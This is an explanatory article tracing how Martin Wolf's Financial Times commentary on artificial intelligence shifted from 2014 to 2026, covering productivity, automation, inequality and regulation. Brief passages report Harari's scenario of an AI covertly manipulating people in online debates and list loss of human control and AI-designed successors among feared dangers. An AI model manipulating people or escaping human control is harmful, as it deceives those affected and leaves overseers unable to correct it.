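# Martin Wolf on artificial intelligence: how his Financial Times commentary changed from 2014 to 2026, and how it has held up

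## What did Wolf say about intelligent machines before 2023?

Martin Wolf (born 1946) is a British economic journalist and the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*. He studied at Oxford and won the Gerald Loeb lifetime achievement award for business journalism in 2019. Bankers, executives and government officials read his column, and newspapers abroad carry it. The Brazilian daily *Valor Econômico* printed the first of his 2014 pieces on robots under the title *As tecnologias inteligentes* (2014). Wolf approached artificial intelligence with an economist's questions about output, wages, ownership and political power, and his early columns on it are important mainly for his answers to those questions.

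Wolf's commentary repeatedly uses a few economic terms, including "general purpose technology", which means a technology, such as electricity or the computer, that businesses use across the economy and that changes how they do many other things. The economic gains from such technologies tend to come late. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors at first made up a small fraction of the economy. Electricity took about 40 years to transform the factory. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, the economist Paul Krugman said this was because owners had to abandon cramped six-storey mills, built around a single steam engine, for sprawling one-storey plants.

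Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital. If a country's output rises by 3 per cent in a year, and extra hours and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, total factor productivity has grown by about 1 per cent. Economists use it to gauge technical progress because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment.

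### The two columns of February 2014

Wolf's starting point was *The Second Machine Age*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the machines of the first age had multiplied muscle and that computers would now multiply intelligence. In "If robots divide us, they will conquer", which The Irish Times reprinted under another title, Wolf countered with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had surged in the 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed again, and other big rich economies had done worse.

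Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that official statistics understate the benefits of digital technology. Gross domestic product (GDP) values things at the price people pay, so it largely misses free services such as Skype and Wikipedia. The statistics also miss gains from new goods. Nobody could buy an iPhone for any sum before June 2007, so its price was in effect infinite, and no price index recorded the fall to its retail price. Wolf accepted much of this argument in 2014, finding it "quite plausible" that digital technology had done far more for welfare, and even for GDP, than the official measures showed. The finance blogger Yves Smith doubted this in Naked Capitalism's *Martin Wolf Sounds Cautionary Note on Rise of Robots*, because heavy use of devices seemed to leave children with poor social skills. Smith also thought the young had most to lose, since entry-level work such as legal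 research and routine coding was already going offshore or to software.

Wolf worried more about who got the gains. The information age had coincided with stagnant median incomes, rising inequality and growing long-term unemployment, and he thought it must have caused some of this. The top 1 per cent of Americans took 22 per cent of all income in 2012, more than double their share in the 1980s. He feared that the rich would grow indifferent to everyone else and that unequal power would make a mockery of democratic citizenship. He gave one sentence, near the end, to the distant future, when thinking machines might "overwhelm our sense of ourselves", much as the best human chess players already knew they were not the best on Earth.

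A week later he turned to jobs and remedies, in a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *Enslave the robots and free the poor*. He cited Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had concluded that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk from automation. According to The New York Review of Books, they had assessed how readily computers could take over each of about 700 kinds of work. The figure therefore measured technical exposure rather than predicting how many workers would lose their jobs, and Wolf reported it as a risk.

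Frey and Osborne put drivers, warehouse staff, office support and production workers among the most exposed to automation. They also included a substantial share of service jobs, a finding that New Matilda (2014), an Australian news site, considered the most important for its readers. They rated high-skill, high-wage occupations "the least susceptible to computer capital". Wolf accepted this ranking and concluded from it that automation would widen the gap between rich and poor. He did not ask whether the ranking might be wrong, although he had reported the week before that Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected computers to take over much routine brainwork.

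Wolf was more wary of other people's strong claims. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute had attributed two-thirds of the rise in top incomes to executive pay and the growth of finance, and Wolf agreed that technology had so far been only one factor. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, two American economists, had argued that robots could make future generations poorer overall, because income would move from young workers to the retired owners of machines, who save less, and investment in both skills and machines would fall. Wolf called this argument ingenious but thought three other outcomes were more likely: laid-off workers might suffer a large adjustment shock, the market wage of unskilled people might fall below any socially acceptable minimum, and incomes might become far more unequal.

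What to do about it took up the rest of the column. Wolf began by playing down education, the usual answer. Nobody knew which skills employers would want in three decades, and it was "surely a fantasy" that everyone could join a creative elite. He proposed instead:

- **Leisure.** The rich had long lived at ease on the toil of others. Machines would let many more people do so without exploiting anyone, and Wolf saw no reason for puritan disapproval.
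- **A basic income.** The state would pay every adult an income and would fund education and training at any age.
- **Taxes on "bads" and on rents.** The money would come from pollution and from rents, meaning income that an owner draws from holding something scarce, such as land or a patent.
- **A public share of intellectual property income.** Property rights exist because society enforces them, so the state could take an automatic cut of the income it protects.
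- **Adequate demand.** If machines raise what an economy can produce, spending has to rise in step, or workers will stay idle. Governments had failed at this for seven years, Wolf noted.

Wolf ended with politics, arguing that intelligent machines could produce a tiny minority of huge winners and a vast number of losers, which he called "techno-feudalism". He said this outcome would be "a choice not a destiny", because institutions decide how an economy shares its gains.

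New Matilda agreed with Wolf's diagnosis but doubted that his remedies were politically feasible, pointing out that the Australian government was then preparing deep cuts in social spending. In London, the Adam Smith Institute's *On the rise of the robots* objected on free-market grounds. It cited research that consumers receive 97 per cent of the value of innovation and entrepreneurs 3 per cent, and argued that this leaves little to tax. It also argued that everyone would end up owning robots that can build other robots, and that capital becomes more plentiful as it becomes more productive, which lowers its price, as happened to farmland after mechanisation in the 1920s and 1930s.

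The consumer share is a serious point against anyone who expects the owners of machines to keep everything, but it is an average. A dismissed lorry driver benefits from cheaper deliveries but loses a wage. The argument about capital doesn't address Wolf's proposal, which was to tax land and intellectual property, not capital in general. The supply of land in central London is fixed, and patents are meant to stop others from making an invention plentiful.

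### "Same as It Ever Was", 2015

In July 2015 Wolf set out the case at greater length in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, under the subtitle "Why the Techno-optimists Are Wrong". He first denied that change was speeding up, using evidence from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Afflictor's *Who Really Cares About The Internet When One Considers Clean Water* reproduces the passage. US output per worker grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year between 1891 and 1972, then by 1.4 per cent a year from 1972 to 1996. Growth returned to the old rate between 1996 and 2004, when businesses took up the internet and email, but slipped to 1.3 per cent from 2004 to 2012. Output per worker doubles in about 30 years at 2.3 per cent a year, but takes about 54 years to double at 1.3 per cent.

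He then returned to mismeasurement, repeating the examples from 2014 almost word for word, including the iPhone, but reached a different verdict. The optimists' points were "correct", he wrote, but "nothing new", because statisticians had been missing the value of inventions since the nineteenth century and had missed far more of it then. His logic is sound, because unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown. To cancel the drop from 2.3 to 1.3 per cent, the gains that GDP overlooks would have to be worth a full percentage point a year more in the age of Facebook than in the age of the telephone and the light bulb.

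Wolf thought the reverse was true and used historical detail to persuade readers. *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (Let's Talk Books and Politics, 2015) quotes Gordon as saying that inventors produced the electric light and a workable internal combustion engine within three months of each other in late 1879. The number of municipal waterworks in America rose tenfold between 1870 and 1900. Clean water and vaccines cut child mortality drastically. Refrigerators kept food safe, washing machines and gas cookers helped free women from housework, and the car rid the streets of manure. Wolf asked who really cared about the internet compared with flushing toilets.

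In *Same as It Ever Was*, a digest for the CFA Institute, a body of investment professionals, Michal Szudejko (2015) complained that the essay rested on assumptions and lacked systematic evidence. That is harsh on the essay's account of the past, where Gordon's series is fairly solid evidence. The criticism is fair for the essay's claims about the future, because a series that stops in 2012 cannot show what computers will do for output in 2030.

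Wolf made an exception to his modest forecast. If the world was approaching the singularity, the point at which artificial intelligence surpasses all human intelligence, then everything must change, he wrote. His forecast therefore covered phones, websites and the robots of the day, but not machines that could outthink people. A decade later, Wolf (2025) restated the exception in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* and conceded that the next few years might at last prove his scepticism about productivity wrong.

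In the second half of the essay, Wolf blamed recent innovations, which he had just called relatively trivial, for stagnant median incomes, long-term unemployment, and wider gaps between high and low earners and between labour and capital. He acknowledged the apparent conflict ("perhaps paradoxically"), but the two claims are consistent, because a technology can greatly change how income is divided while adding little to the total. Suppose one website takes over the trade of a thousand travel agents. Customers save a little time and national output barely changes, but the income that supported a thousand households now goes to a few owners and programmers. In 2014, Wolf had already named the causes of such shifts: worldwide markets in which the winner takes nearly everything, a premium on scarce skills, and rents from intellectual property, such as the gap between what Google's search algorithm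 cost to develop and what it is worth.

If machines are displacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should jump, because the same output would need fewer people. It has not jumped, and the economist Lawrence Summers admitted that he had no compelling answer to this, in a passage Anatole Kaletsky quoted in the British magazine *Prospect*. Wolf's next two columns offer two different answers.

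### From easy optimism to horses, 2016 to 2018

In July 2016, Wolf argued that the displacement was not happening, a view far from the 47 per cent figure of two years earlier. Wolf (2016) rejected both the hope of unprecedented progress and the fear of exceptional job destruction in *Chega de otimismo fácil* ("enough of easy optimism"), the Portuguese version of his column on Gordon's new book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Two-thirds of American consumption in 2014 went on services such as rent, health care, education and personal care. Wolf observed that the problem with jobs in those sectors is that they are hard to eliminate. As spending shifts towards work that machines can barely speed up, average productivity growth falls.

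By 2016 Wolf went further on technical progress than before, arguing that total factor productivity showed only two bursts of rapid innovation in America, a great one from 1920 to 1970 and a much weaker one from 1994 to 2004. He also saw no reason to think that official figures understated growth more than they used to, noting that statisticians had no price index for cars until 1935, decades after cars were invented. In 2014 he had partly accepted the optimists' case about mismeasurement, but he now rejected it as an explanation for the slowdown.

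Kaletsky thought Gordon had explained the wrong slowdown. The end of the electrical and motor age explained well enough why annual growth in US output per person fell from 2.41 per cent to 1.77 per cent around 1970, but not why growth stalled decades later. Kaletsky blamed the later stall on the aftermath of the financial crisis, when governments cut spending and raised taxes while demand was weak, and on overstated inflation figures, which made real growth look too low. He thought Gordon had projected about ten poor years indefinitely, the same error the book mocks in experts who thought around 1918 that electricity and the car had little potential left.

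The charge about demand also applies to Wolf. In 2014 he complained of seven years of inadequate demand, and in 2016 he attributed the weak figures to a shortage of important inventions. Both causes can operate at once, but a slump in demand ends and a shortage of inventions may not, so the forecast depends heavily on how much each contributes. Kaletsky's warning against extrapolation is the strongest point in the exchange against Gordon, and against Wolf for relying on Gordon.

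By June 2018 Wolf was taking mass displacement seriously again. In the opening paragraph of his new column, which the asset manager Ostrum reproduced in English, he asked whether human beings would become "as economically irrelevant as horses". The economist Wassily Leontief had made the comparison in 1983, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee had developed it in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. Their long record of surviving new machines did not protect them from the combustion engine, and by 1960 only three million were left.

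Wolf based his column *Work in the age of intelligent machines* (2018) on Adair Turner's lecture *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018). Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, treated it as only a matter of time before machines could do most present jobs better and more cheaply than people, because processing power keeps growing, software costs nothing to copy, and machine learning extends what software can do. The low-paid and less educated would suffer first, which had also been Wolf's view in 2014.

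Turner also had a solution to Summers's puzzle, included in the full Spanish translation of the column on Lampadia, a Peruvian site. Workers displaced from manufacturing by machines move into care work and shops, where pay is low and productivity hardly grows, which lowers average productivity growth. Of the ten American occupations expected to add the most jobs between 2014 and 2024, eight paid less than the national average. Other people, often very well paid, go into competitive work that adds little to total output, such as lobbying, trading and tax law. Rapid automation can therefore coincide with weak productivity growth, and inequality rises as well. This answer is better than Wolf's from 2016 because it does not require him to deny that rapid automation is happening.

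Wolf's remedies also changed. As long as people who wanted work could reasonably hope to find it, he now thought the crucial policy was to subsidise jobs, alongside good public health care, education and transport. He kept his 2014 proposals to tax land and intellectual property, and added that governments almost certainly protected intellectual property too strongly. His medium-term proposals did not include the universal basic income. For a distant future in which few people could produce anything of economic value, he offered a choice between sharing the abundance, with civilised leisure for all, and a techno-feudal order in which the owners kept crowds of cheap human servants for the pleasure of dominating them.

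Brynjolfsson and McAfee had been more hopeful about that choice. They wrote that people want the company and service of other people and, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and even revolt. Alaska already paid each eligible resident a dividend from its oil fund, $1,884 in 2014, and voters had approved the fund by two to one. Wolf had also called the outcome a choice in 2014, but in 2018 he was less sure that voters would be able to choose. He wrote that slow growth with widening inequality was inconsistent with stable democracy and might end in plutocracy, populist autocracy or a mixture of the two. He added, almost as a joke, that in the long run our descendants would make these decisions, provided the machines let them.

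## How did his view change between 2023 and 2025?

Wolf returned to his comparison between people and horses in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence*, Wolf (2023) wrote that Britain had 3.3 million horses in 1900 and has since lost about three-quarters of them, keeping the rest for recreation. In 2018 he had asked whether people might become economically irrelevant in the same way. Now he added creativity to the things machines might do better than people, and told those who thought the threat was remote that this was "a matter of belief".

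### The May 2023 column

For the nearer future, Wolf relied on a paper by David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several colleagues. They distinguish innovations that automate, which replace workers in a task and so reduce demand for their kind of labour, from innovations that augment, which make workers more useful and create new specialities. Most people today work in specialities that appeared only after 1940. Before 1980 this new work was mainly in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but since then it has mainly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. Over the past four decades, automation has also destroyed demand for labour faster than before, and augmentation has not sped up to match. Wolf did not find this "very cheering", especially as productivity had grown only modestly since 1980.

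Autor gave Wolf a distinction that his earlier columns lacked. In 2014 Wolf had reported how many jobs machines might be able to do. On Autor's account, we can infer little from that number, because the result depends on what employers use the machines for. A hospital, for example, can use the same software to cut its clerical staff or to let nurses do some of doctors' work.

Wolf took his forecast from Goldman Sachs, whose economists estimated that generative AI might add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. That is very large by the standards of his earlier writing. Added to the 1.3 per cent a year he had quoted for 2004 to 2012, it gives 2.8 per cent, which is above the average for the age of electricity and the motor car and would double output per worker in about 25 years instead of 54. He included the bank's caveat that the timing was uncertain, but did not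 mention that he had argued against similar hopes in 2015 and 2016.

The bank also thought AI could automate 18 per cent of work worldwide, and put the exposed share of American work at between 15 and 35 per cent. Social Europe's *The promise and peril of generative AI* gave more alarming figures from the same research, with 300 million full-time jobs and two-thirds of European and American workers exposed. The figures are compatible because a lawyer who could hand a quarter of the day's tasks to a machine counts as one exposed worker but only a quarter of an exposed job. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, they all measure exposure.

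The biggest change from 2014 was in who stood to lose. Frey and Osborne had rated well-paid, highly skilled occupations the safest, and Wolf had based his fears about inequality on that ranking. Goldman Sachs put legal work, architecture and engineering among the most vulnerable, alongside office administration, and construction, installation and maintenance among the least. Of these groups, only office workers were near the top of both rankings. Wolf now feared "downward mobility of the middle and upper-middle classes". He did not point out that he had changed his mind, but the evidence justified the change. It also makes Autor's history more worrying than Wolf said, since the professions that had supplied most of the good new jobs since 1980 were now among the most exposed.

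He did not think people would vanish as the horses had. "They have votes, too," he wrote, which was Brynjolfsson and McAfee's old answer to the comparison. The rest of the column gives reasons to doubt that votes will be enough. AI might bring honest judges and better science, but also perfect fakes, stronger monopolies, almost complete surveillance by states and companies, and far more effective manipulation of elections. He quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, for whom "democracy is a conversation, and conversations rely on language". Harari (2023), in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, had just described how such manipulation might work. Someone debating abortion online may unknowingly be arguing with a program that cannot be persuaded and can keep refining its message until it changes that person's mind.

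Wolf also cited Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist, who wanted society to understand such harms before releasing AI. Wolf concluded that this was impossible. He contrasted AI with drugs, which have a known target, the human body, and a known purpose, some kind of cure, so a regulator can test whether a drug works and whom it hurts. AI is a general purpose technology that may alter economies, military power, education, science and the way people think, all at once. Predicting its effects, he argued, would be like trying to foresee the consequences of the printing press in the fifteenth century. People would also disagree about which effects they wanted, and any countries that did agree could not stop the others. Wolf's example was China, which gave up projecting naval power in 1433 and was eventually defeated by countries that had not.

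The comparison with drugs is a good argument against approving or banning AI as a single product, but a weaker one against regulation in general. Electricity is also a general purpose technology, and governments regulate wiring, power stations and appliances without having predicted everything electricity would do. The Chinese example shows that a country may be worse off if it holds back when its rivals do not. It provides little evidence about restraint that rivals agree on, which Wolf (2026) eventually proposed in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*.

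In 2023 Wolf saw no way to stop AI. He compared humanity to Doctor Faustus, who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge and power, and added that we are many Faustuses competing with one another. People had not given up social media despite warnings about its effects on children, he argued, and they would not give up AI either. "The AI revolution will roll on," he wrote. In 2014 he had called the social outcome of intelligent machines a choice, by which he meant how the gains are divided. Someone can believe that a technology is unstoppable and still want to tax its owners, but the 2023 column proposes no taxes, basic income or job subsidies, and its mood is much more fatalistic. He later changed his mind about whether to accept AI's advance, too. In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), he backs slowing innovation down.

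### Extinction and democracy

In his May 2023 column, Wolf described the loss of jobs, privacy, elections and perhaps people's idea of what they are, but he did not argue that AI might kill everyone. He mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had resigned from Google, but did not give Hinton's reasons.

Wolf almost certainly knew of the other fear, that AI could cause human extinction. In April his own newspaper had run an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. On 30 May, twenty days after Wolf's column, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google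 DeepMind. Wolf seems not to have discussed the statement in the rest of 2023, as no column or article in which he does so has come to light.

The statement's critics were closer to Wolf's way of thinking. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Nearly every harm on Wolf's list comes from such people, whether monopolists, plutocrats, spies or political propagandists. *Martin Wolf on his best economics books of the year*, which Columbia University dates to November 2023, has the same emphasis. Reviewing Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires*, Wolf called it crucial "whether tech controls democracy or democracy controls tech". He also included Yanis Varoufakis's *Techno-Feudalism*, in which the former Greek finance minister claims that the big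 technology companies have replaced capitalism with a system of "cloud rents", charges for access to what they own. Wolf, who had been using the word since 2014, thought this "not altogether wrong".

This concern came out of the book he published that year, *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism*, which is about the strained partnership between capitalism, which distributes power by wealth, and democracy, which gives everyone one vote. Wolf thinks each needs the other, and that the partnership fails when the economy stops benefiting most people and the rich buy political influence. The political scientist Jonathan Hopkin, in *Power to the People*, calls this outlook "pessimistic liberalism". After writing nearly 500 pages on how economic disappointment damages democracies, Wolf would naturally consider how lawyers and office staff will vote if AI threatens their jobs, and who owns the technology.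 Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Technology* grouped his book with *Power and Progress*, in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technical progress enriches most people only when they are organised well enough to demand a share. MIT reported that Wolf put *Power and Progress* on his summer reading list for 2023.

The approach works well for harms that pass through wages, ownership and elections, but it is little help in judging whether engineers can control a system more capable than they are, a question Wolf did not ask in 2023.

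### After Davos, January 2025

Twenty months later, Wolf had two new sources, both heads of leading AI laboratories. At the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, he had listened to public interviews with Hassabis, who had recently shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

Hassabis talked about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out one structure had typically taken a doctoral student a whole PhD. AlphaFold had done 200 million, equivalent to a billion years of student labour at five years each, and DeepMind had given the results away. Wolf concluded hopefully that medicine might make 50 to 100 years of normal progress in five or ten. The example does not fully support this conclusion, because knowing a protein's shape helps researchers look for a drug, but they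 must still test the drug on patients, and diseases that develop slowly take years to study.

He was more sceptical of Amodei's phrase for what was coming, "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". He proposed testing for genius by giving an AI only the physics known up to 1906 and seeing whether it could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

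The date is well chosen, because the machine would have most of the mathematics and one of the best clues but would still need a new idea about what gravity is. It would have special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, from the 1850s, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for almost half a century. It would not have Einstein's insight of 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and he needed another eight years to get from there to the finished theory. The test is awkward to run, because modern training text contains the answer. Almost every human physicist in history would also fail it, and Wolf's economic argument did not depend on a machine passing. He expected problem-solving on this scale to have remarkable effects "whether 'genius' level or not".

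He was now openly undecided about those effects. He cited a 2023 paper by Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger, apparently the one in the *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) issue of the IMF's quarterly magazine. AI might do as little for productivity as earlier computers had, or productivity might soar and cause large disruption. In his concession about the 2015 essay, he said only that events "might" prove him wrong, and he still described recent growth in total factor productivity as modest. But by 2025 he thought a boom plausible, whereas in 2016 he had argued that there were no historical grounds for expecting one.

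Wolf thought the workers at risk were those whose asset was "trained, but largely routine, intelligence". He returned to the idea of techno-feudalism, and worried that many new treatments would raise the cost of health care and of much longer lives. He also asked whether people were ready to live alongside their great-great-grandparents.

Since 2023 he had added to his list of dangers, which already included surveillance and fakes, the use of AI by hostile states, terrorists and mass murderers, and the question of what moral judgements to let it make in war. These new dangers are more violent, but people still carry them out or allow them. He came closest to treating machines as a danger in themselves when he ended with a reference to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity has long ago destroyed its thinking machines. In the passage he quoted, the complaint is that the machines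 had usurped people's "sense of beauty" and their selfhood, so even here the harm was to human identity.

Hassabis wanted effective global limits on how people use AI. Wolf asked whether China and the United States would work together on safety and answered that it "seems unlikely", because international co-operation had broken down and the two governments disagreed about what the technology was for. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had also just startled investors with a cheap and capable model, which Wolf took as proof that no country would monopolise AI. That makes the lack of co-operation more serious, since an American decision to hold back would bind only Americans. Wolf thought the fear of thinking machines in *Dune* might prove wise, but AI was "out of Pandora's Box".

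### The conversation with Krugman, June 2025

On 20 June 2025 Wolf recorded a discussion of AI with Krugman for a series they were making together. Krugman, the more sceptical of the two, thought the systems were not really intelligent, though they translated well and wrote decent basic code. Wolf replied that they seemed to have passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Krugman thought this only showed that Turing had chosen a poor test.

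Wolf suggested that AI might follow electricity's 40-year course, with effects that would come later than enthusiasts expected but be larger than most people thought. Krugman said that in principle he should agree, but he saw companies rushing to install AI before anyone had shown it was useful, and making their search engines worse in the process. Wolf then noted that factory owners had to rebuild before they benefited from electric motors, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot the sort of question they used to give a law clerk. This difference weakens his comparison. If firms can replace clerks without reorganising, jobs may disappear well before the large productivity gains arrive.

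Wolf had read that employers in several countries were recruiting far fewer graduates, and Krugman confirmed that openings for them in the United States had fallen abruptly. Neither was willing to blame AI. Krugman found the drop suspiciously sudden and pointed out that American tariff policy had become erratic at the same time.

Wolf raised the gloomiest idea in the conversation, as devil's advocate. If machines do most analytical work and robots improve as well, wages could fall sharply. An employer will not pay a worker more than that worker adds to output, so if a machine can add the same for very little, the wage has to fall towards the machine's cost. Everyone might have a job but earn barely enough to live on. In 2014 Wolf had feared this for the unskilled, but now he was asking whether it could happen to "a very large part of the labour force".

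Krugman granted that it was possible but thought it unlikely, judging from history. Economists had worried about machinery since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, and people had always found other things to do. His example was American coal mining, which employed more than half a million people just after the Second World War. By 2000 the mines produced more coal with 85 per cent fewer workers, and mass unemployment had not followed. The example is sound, but miners could move to jobs that mining machinery could not do, and Wolf was asking about machines that might do the next job too. Krugman's better reply was that such machines did not exist. He said that robot plumbers were a long way off and that AI was bad at common sense.

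They also differed over what a shock to office work would do to society. Autor had told Wolf on a podcast that AI should be easier to absorb than the surge of Chinese imports after 2001, because its effects would be spread across the country, whereas the imports had closed factories in particular towns. According to MIT News, he also told Wolf not to expect "an economic implosion of work anytime in the near future". Wolf was more worried about the politics. About 5 per cent of his generation in Britain had gone to university, against 40 per cent now, and the share had risen because professional jobs had multiplied. If those jobs shrank, the country would have many educated and angry people. Krugman saw a possible benefit. He had grown up on a street where plumbers lived beside middle managers like his father, and AI might bring that equality back by making desk work cheaper.

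On wealth, Wolf feared that a few companies would become "feudal lords over us all", because only they could afford the enormous investments and because some of their owners had already helped to decide an American election. He had also been writing about whether AI companies should have to pay for the books, music and pictures they train on. Three days after the recording, in *The copyright war between the AI industry and creatives*, Wolf (2025) called it "abhorrent" to hand over the work of Britain's creative industries for free. These industries had added £126 billion to the economy in 2022, about 5 per cent of GDP, and employed 2.4 million people, and he doubted that the British AI industry would ever be worth as much. That comparison is unfair to AI, since most of the gains from a general purpose technology go to the businesses that use it. The column also seems at odds with his view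 in 2018 that governments protected intellectual property too strongly. His dislike of rents connects the two positions, since he did not want technology companies to collect the income from other people's work.

Krugman was not convinced that AI would concentrate wealth further. He attributed the great technology fortunes to network effects, meaning that people use Amazon or Excel largely because everyone else does, and he could not tell whether AI would strengthen these effects or help smaller rivals overcome them. AI needs vast server farms and huge amounts of electricity, so it might favour whoever has the most money to invest, inside the technology industry or outside it. Wolf thought that, for the moment, the people with the most money to invest were mostly those who already had technology fortunes.

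## Why did he come to favour slowing AI down in 2026?

Wolf wrote about AI in three consecutive weeks of June 2026, and in September he backed slowing its development. He had not recommended this before, and in his 2023 Faustus column he had expected AI to keep advancing regardless.

### Boon, bane or bubble?

In the first June column, which a blogger copied under the title *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble*, Wolf asked whether AI was a boon, a bane or a bubble. He wrote as someone who knew "next to nothing" about the technology, and started with the bubble, the part closest to his own field. The Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of the early eighteenth century ruined some investors and changed little, but the railway and dotcom booms formed around something real and left behind tracks and fibre-optic cable after share prices had collapsed.

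Wolf tentatively classed AI with the railways. He noted that Anthropic's revenue was rising very fast and that the chipmaker Nvidia's profits had soared along with its shares, whereas the profits of Cisco, a star of the dotcom boom, had only doubled in the two years to July 2000. He also cited an analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research body, suggesting that AI was already producing a huge "hidden jump" in US output. In 2016 he had seen no reason to think that official figures missed more growth than they used to, but he did not raise that objection here.

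He then drew up lists of benefits and dangers with the help of ChatGPT. The benefits included better health care, faster science and cleaner energy. Loss of human control and accountability topped the list of dangers, which also included new pathogens, mass unemployment, surveillance and "vast concentrations of power in the hands of monsters". Wolf called both lists entirely plausible. He had hardly mentioned loss of control in his columns of 2023 and 2025, where nearly every harm came from people using machines badly.

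He concluded that AI is more than an ordinary general purpose technology because it might change almost everything, which makes it "existential". He seems to have meant that AI could transform human life, not that it would end it. He wrote that humanity would "pause the whole thing" if it had any collective sense and could stop itself, but added that it has neither the sense nor the capacity. He was therefore expressing a wish and not yet making a proposal. Companies and governments were already competing, and he assumed that someone would make AI do whatever it can do.

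He also did not think the world could control AI by copying its existing controls on dangerous technology. Controls on nuclear weapons and new drugs had worked relatively well, he wrote, but they "cannot be precedents", because only states have owned nuclear weapons so far, and drugs are a single class of products.

### Accountability and the two races

A week later, in his column on why the world must agree to regulate AI, Wolf grouped the harms into a collapse of fundamental human values, some huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. On values, he asked whether people would still make the effort to understand things once machines did the thinking for them. He spent longer on accountability. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had announced the creation of a "non-human corporation", and Harari had replied that a country that grants AIs legal personhood might turn into "an AI state".

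The law treats companies as persons, but a chief executive who breaks the law can go to prison. A program has no liberty to lose and does not suffer, so Wolf could not see what punishing it would mean. He also could not see who would answer for war crimes once AI directed robot armies. This is his strongest argument because it does not depend on how capable AI becomes. A mediocre program with the power to sign contracts or fire weapons raises the same problem. But the argument supports a law about who is responsible for what AI does, which a government could pass without slowing AI.

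The specific dangers of what AI models can do give more reason for delay. Anthropic had warned that its own model, Mythos, posed a threat to cyber security. Wolf pointed out that almost everything people rely on runs on computer systems, so if AI could disrupt them, life would become "radically insecure" and criminals could extort without limit. Delay would let the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Wolf also found it terrifying that someone might use AI to design a lethal pathogen.

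To explain why nobody was taking that time, Wolf turned to the historian Niall Ferguson of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Ferguson describes two arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. The American government could prevent this by imposing the same rules on all of them, but it has chosen not to, largely, Ferguson argues, because it fears falling behind China. He therefore thinks the United States needs an agreement with China to control the "mafia-like" competition among American companies.

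Wolf proposed that the two governments identify the biggest dangers and agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty", although he had said in his opening paragraph that regulation would in all probability fail.

A law on American companies is politically difficult for the reason Ferguson gives, but "necessary condition" is too strong. A government can require companies to test a model for a few weeks before release without letting a rival win the race, and Wolf soon saw a role for a regulator outside both countries.

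### Remedies, 17 June

Wolf began *We have to manage the AI revolution*, on FT中文网, the newspaper's Chinese site, with a post from Anthropic. The company reported that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that the trend, taken far enough, pointed to a system capable of "autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It thought that slowing the technology down, if possible, would "likely be a good thing". Wolf argued that if even a leader in AI was fearful, everyone else's fears could only grow.

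Anthropic's post strengthened a view Wolf already held. Anthropic published it on 4 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA* (Wolf, 2026), the Portuguese version of his column on regulation, appeared on 11 June. In it, Wolf dated his bubble column to the previous week. The post and the bubble column therefore came out at about the same time, and in the column Wolf wished for a pause without mentioning the post.

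He was much less sure about jobs. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, had found that one worker in four was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent of employment was in the most exposed category. His colleague John Burn-Murdoch had noted that AI was producing many more apps without a matching rise in their use. But the technology investor Vinod Khosla was certain that AI would do 80 per cent of the valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs. Wolf thought scepticism about the speed and scale of the change was justified, but he agreed with Khosla about preparing for it, writing that uncertainty "justifies readiness, not complacency".

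He asked for four things:

- **Human liability.** Owners, managers and officials should face criminal and civil penalties for damage that AI causes.
- **Testing before release.** Drug companies may not sell a medicine until it has passed suitable tests, and "something similar" should apply to new AI software.
- **A global agreement.** It would cover testing, control and liability, ideally with China and the United States at its centre. Until then the European Union might act as the regulator of first or last resort, and Wolf thought people trusted it more than either.
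- **Shared gains.** A good part of the extra income and wealth must go to the wider public, because AI might in time devastate the labour market and concentrate economic and political power in very few hands.

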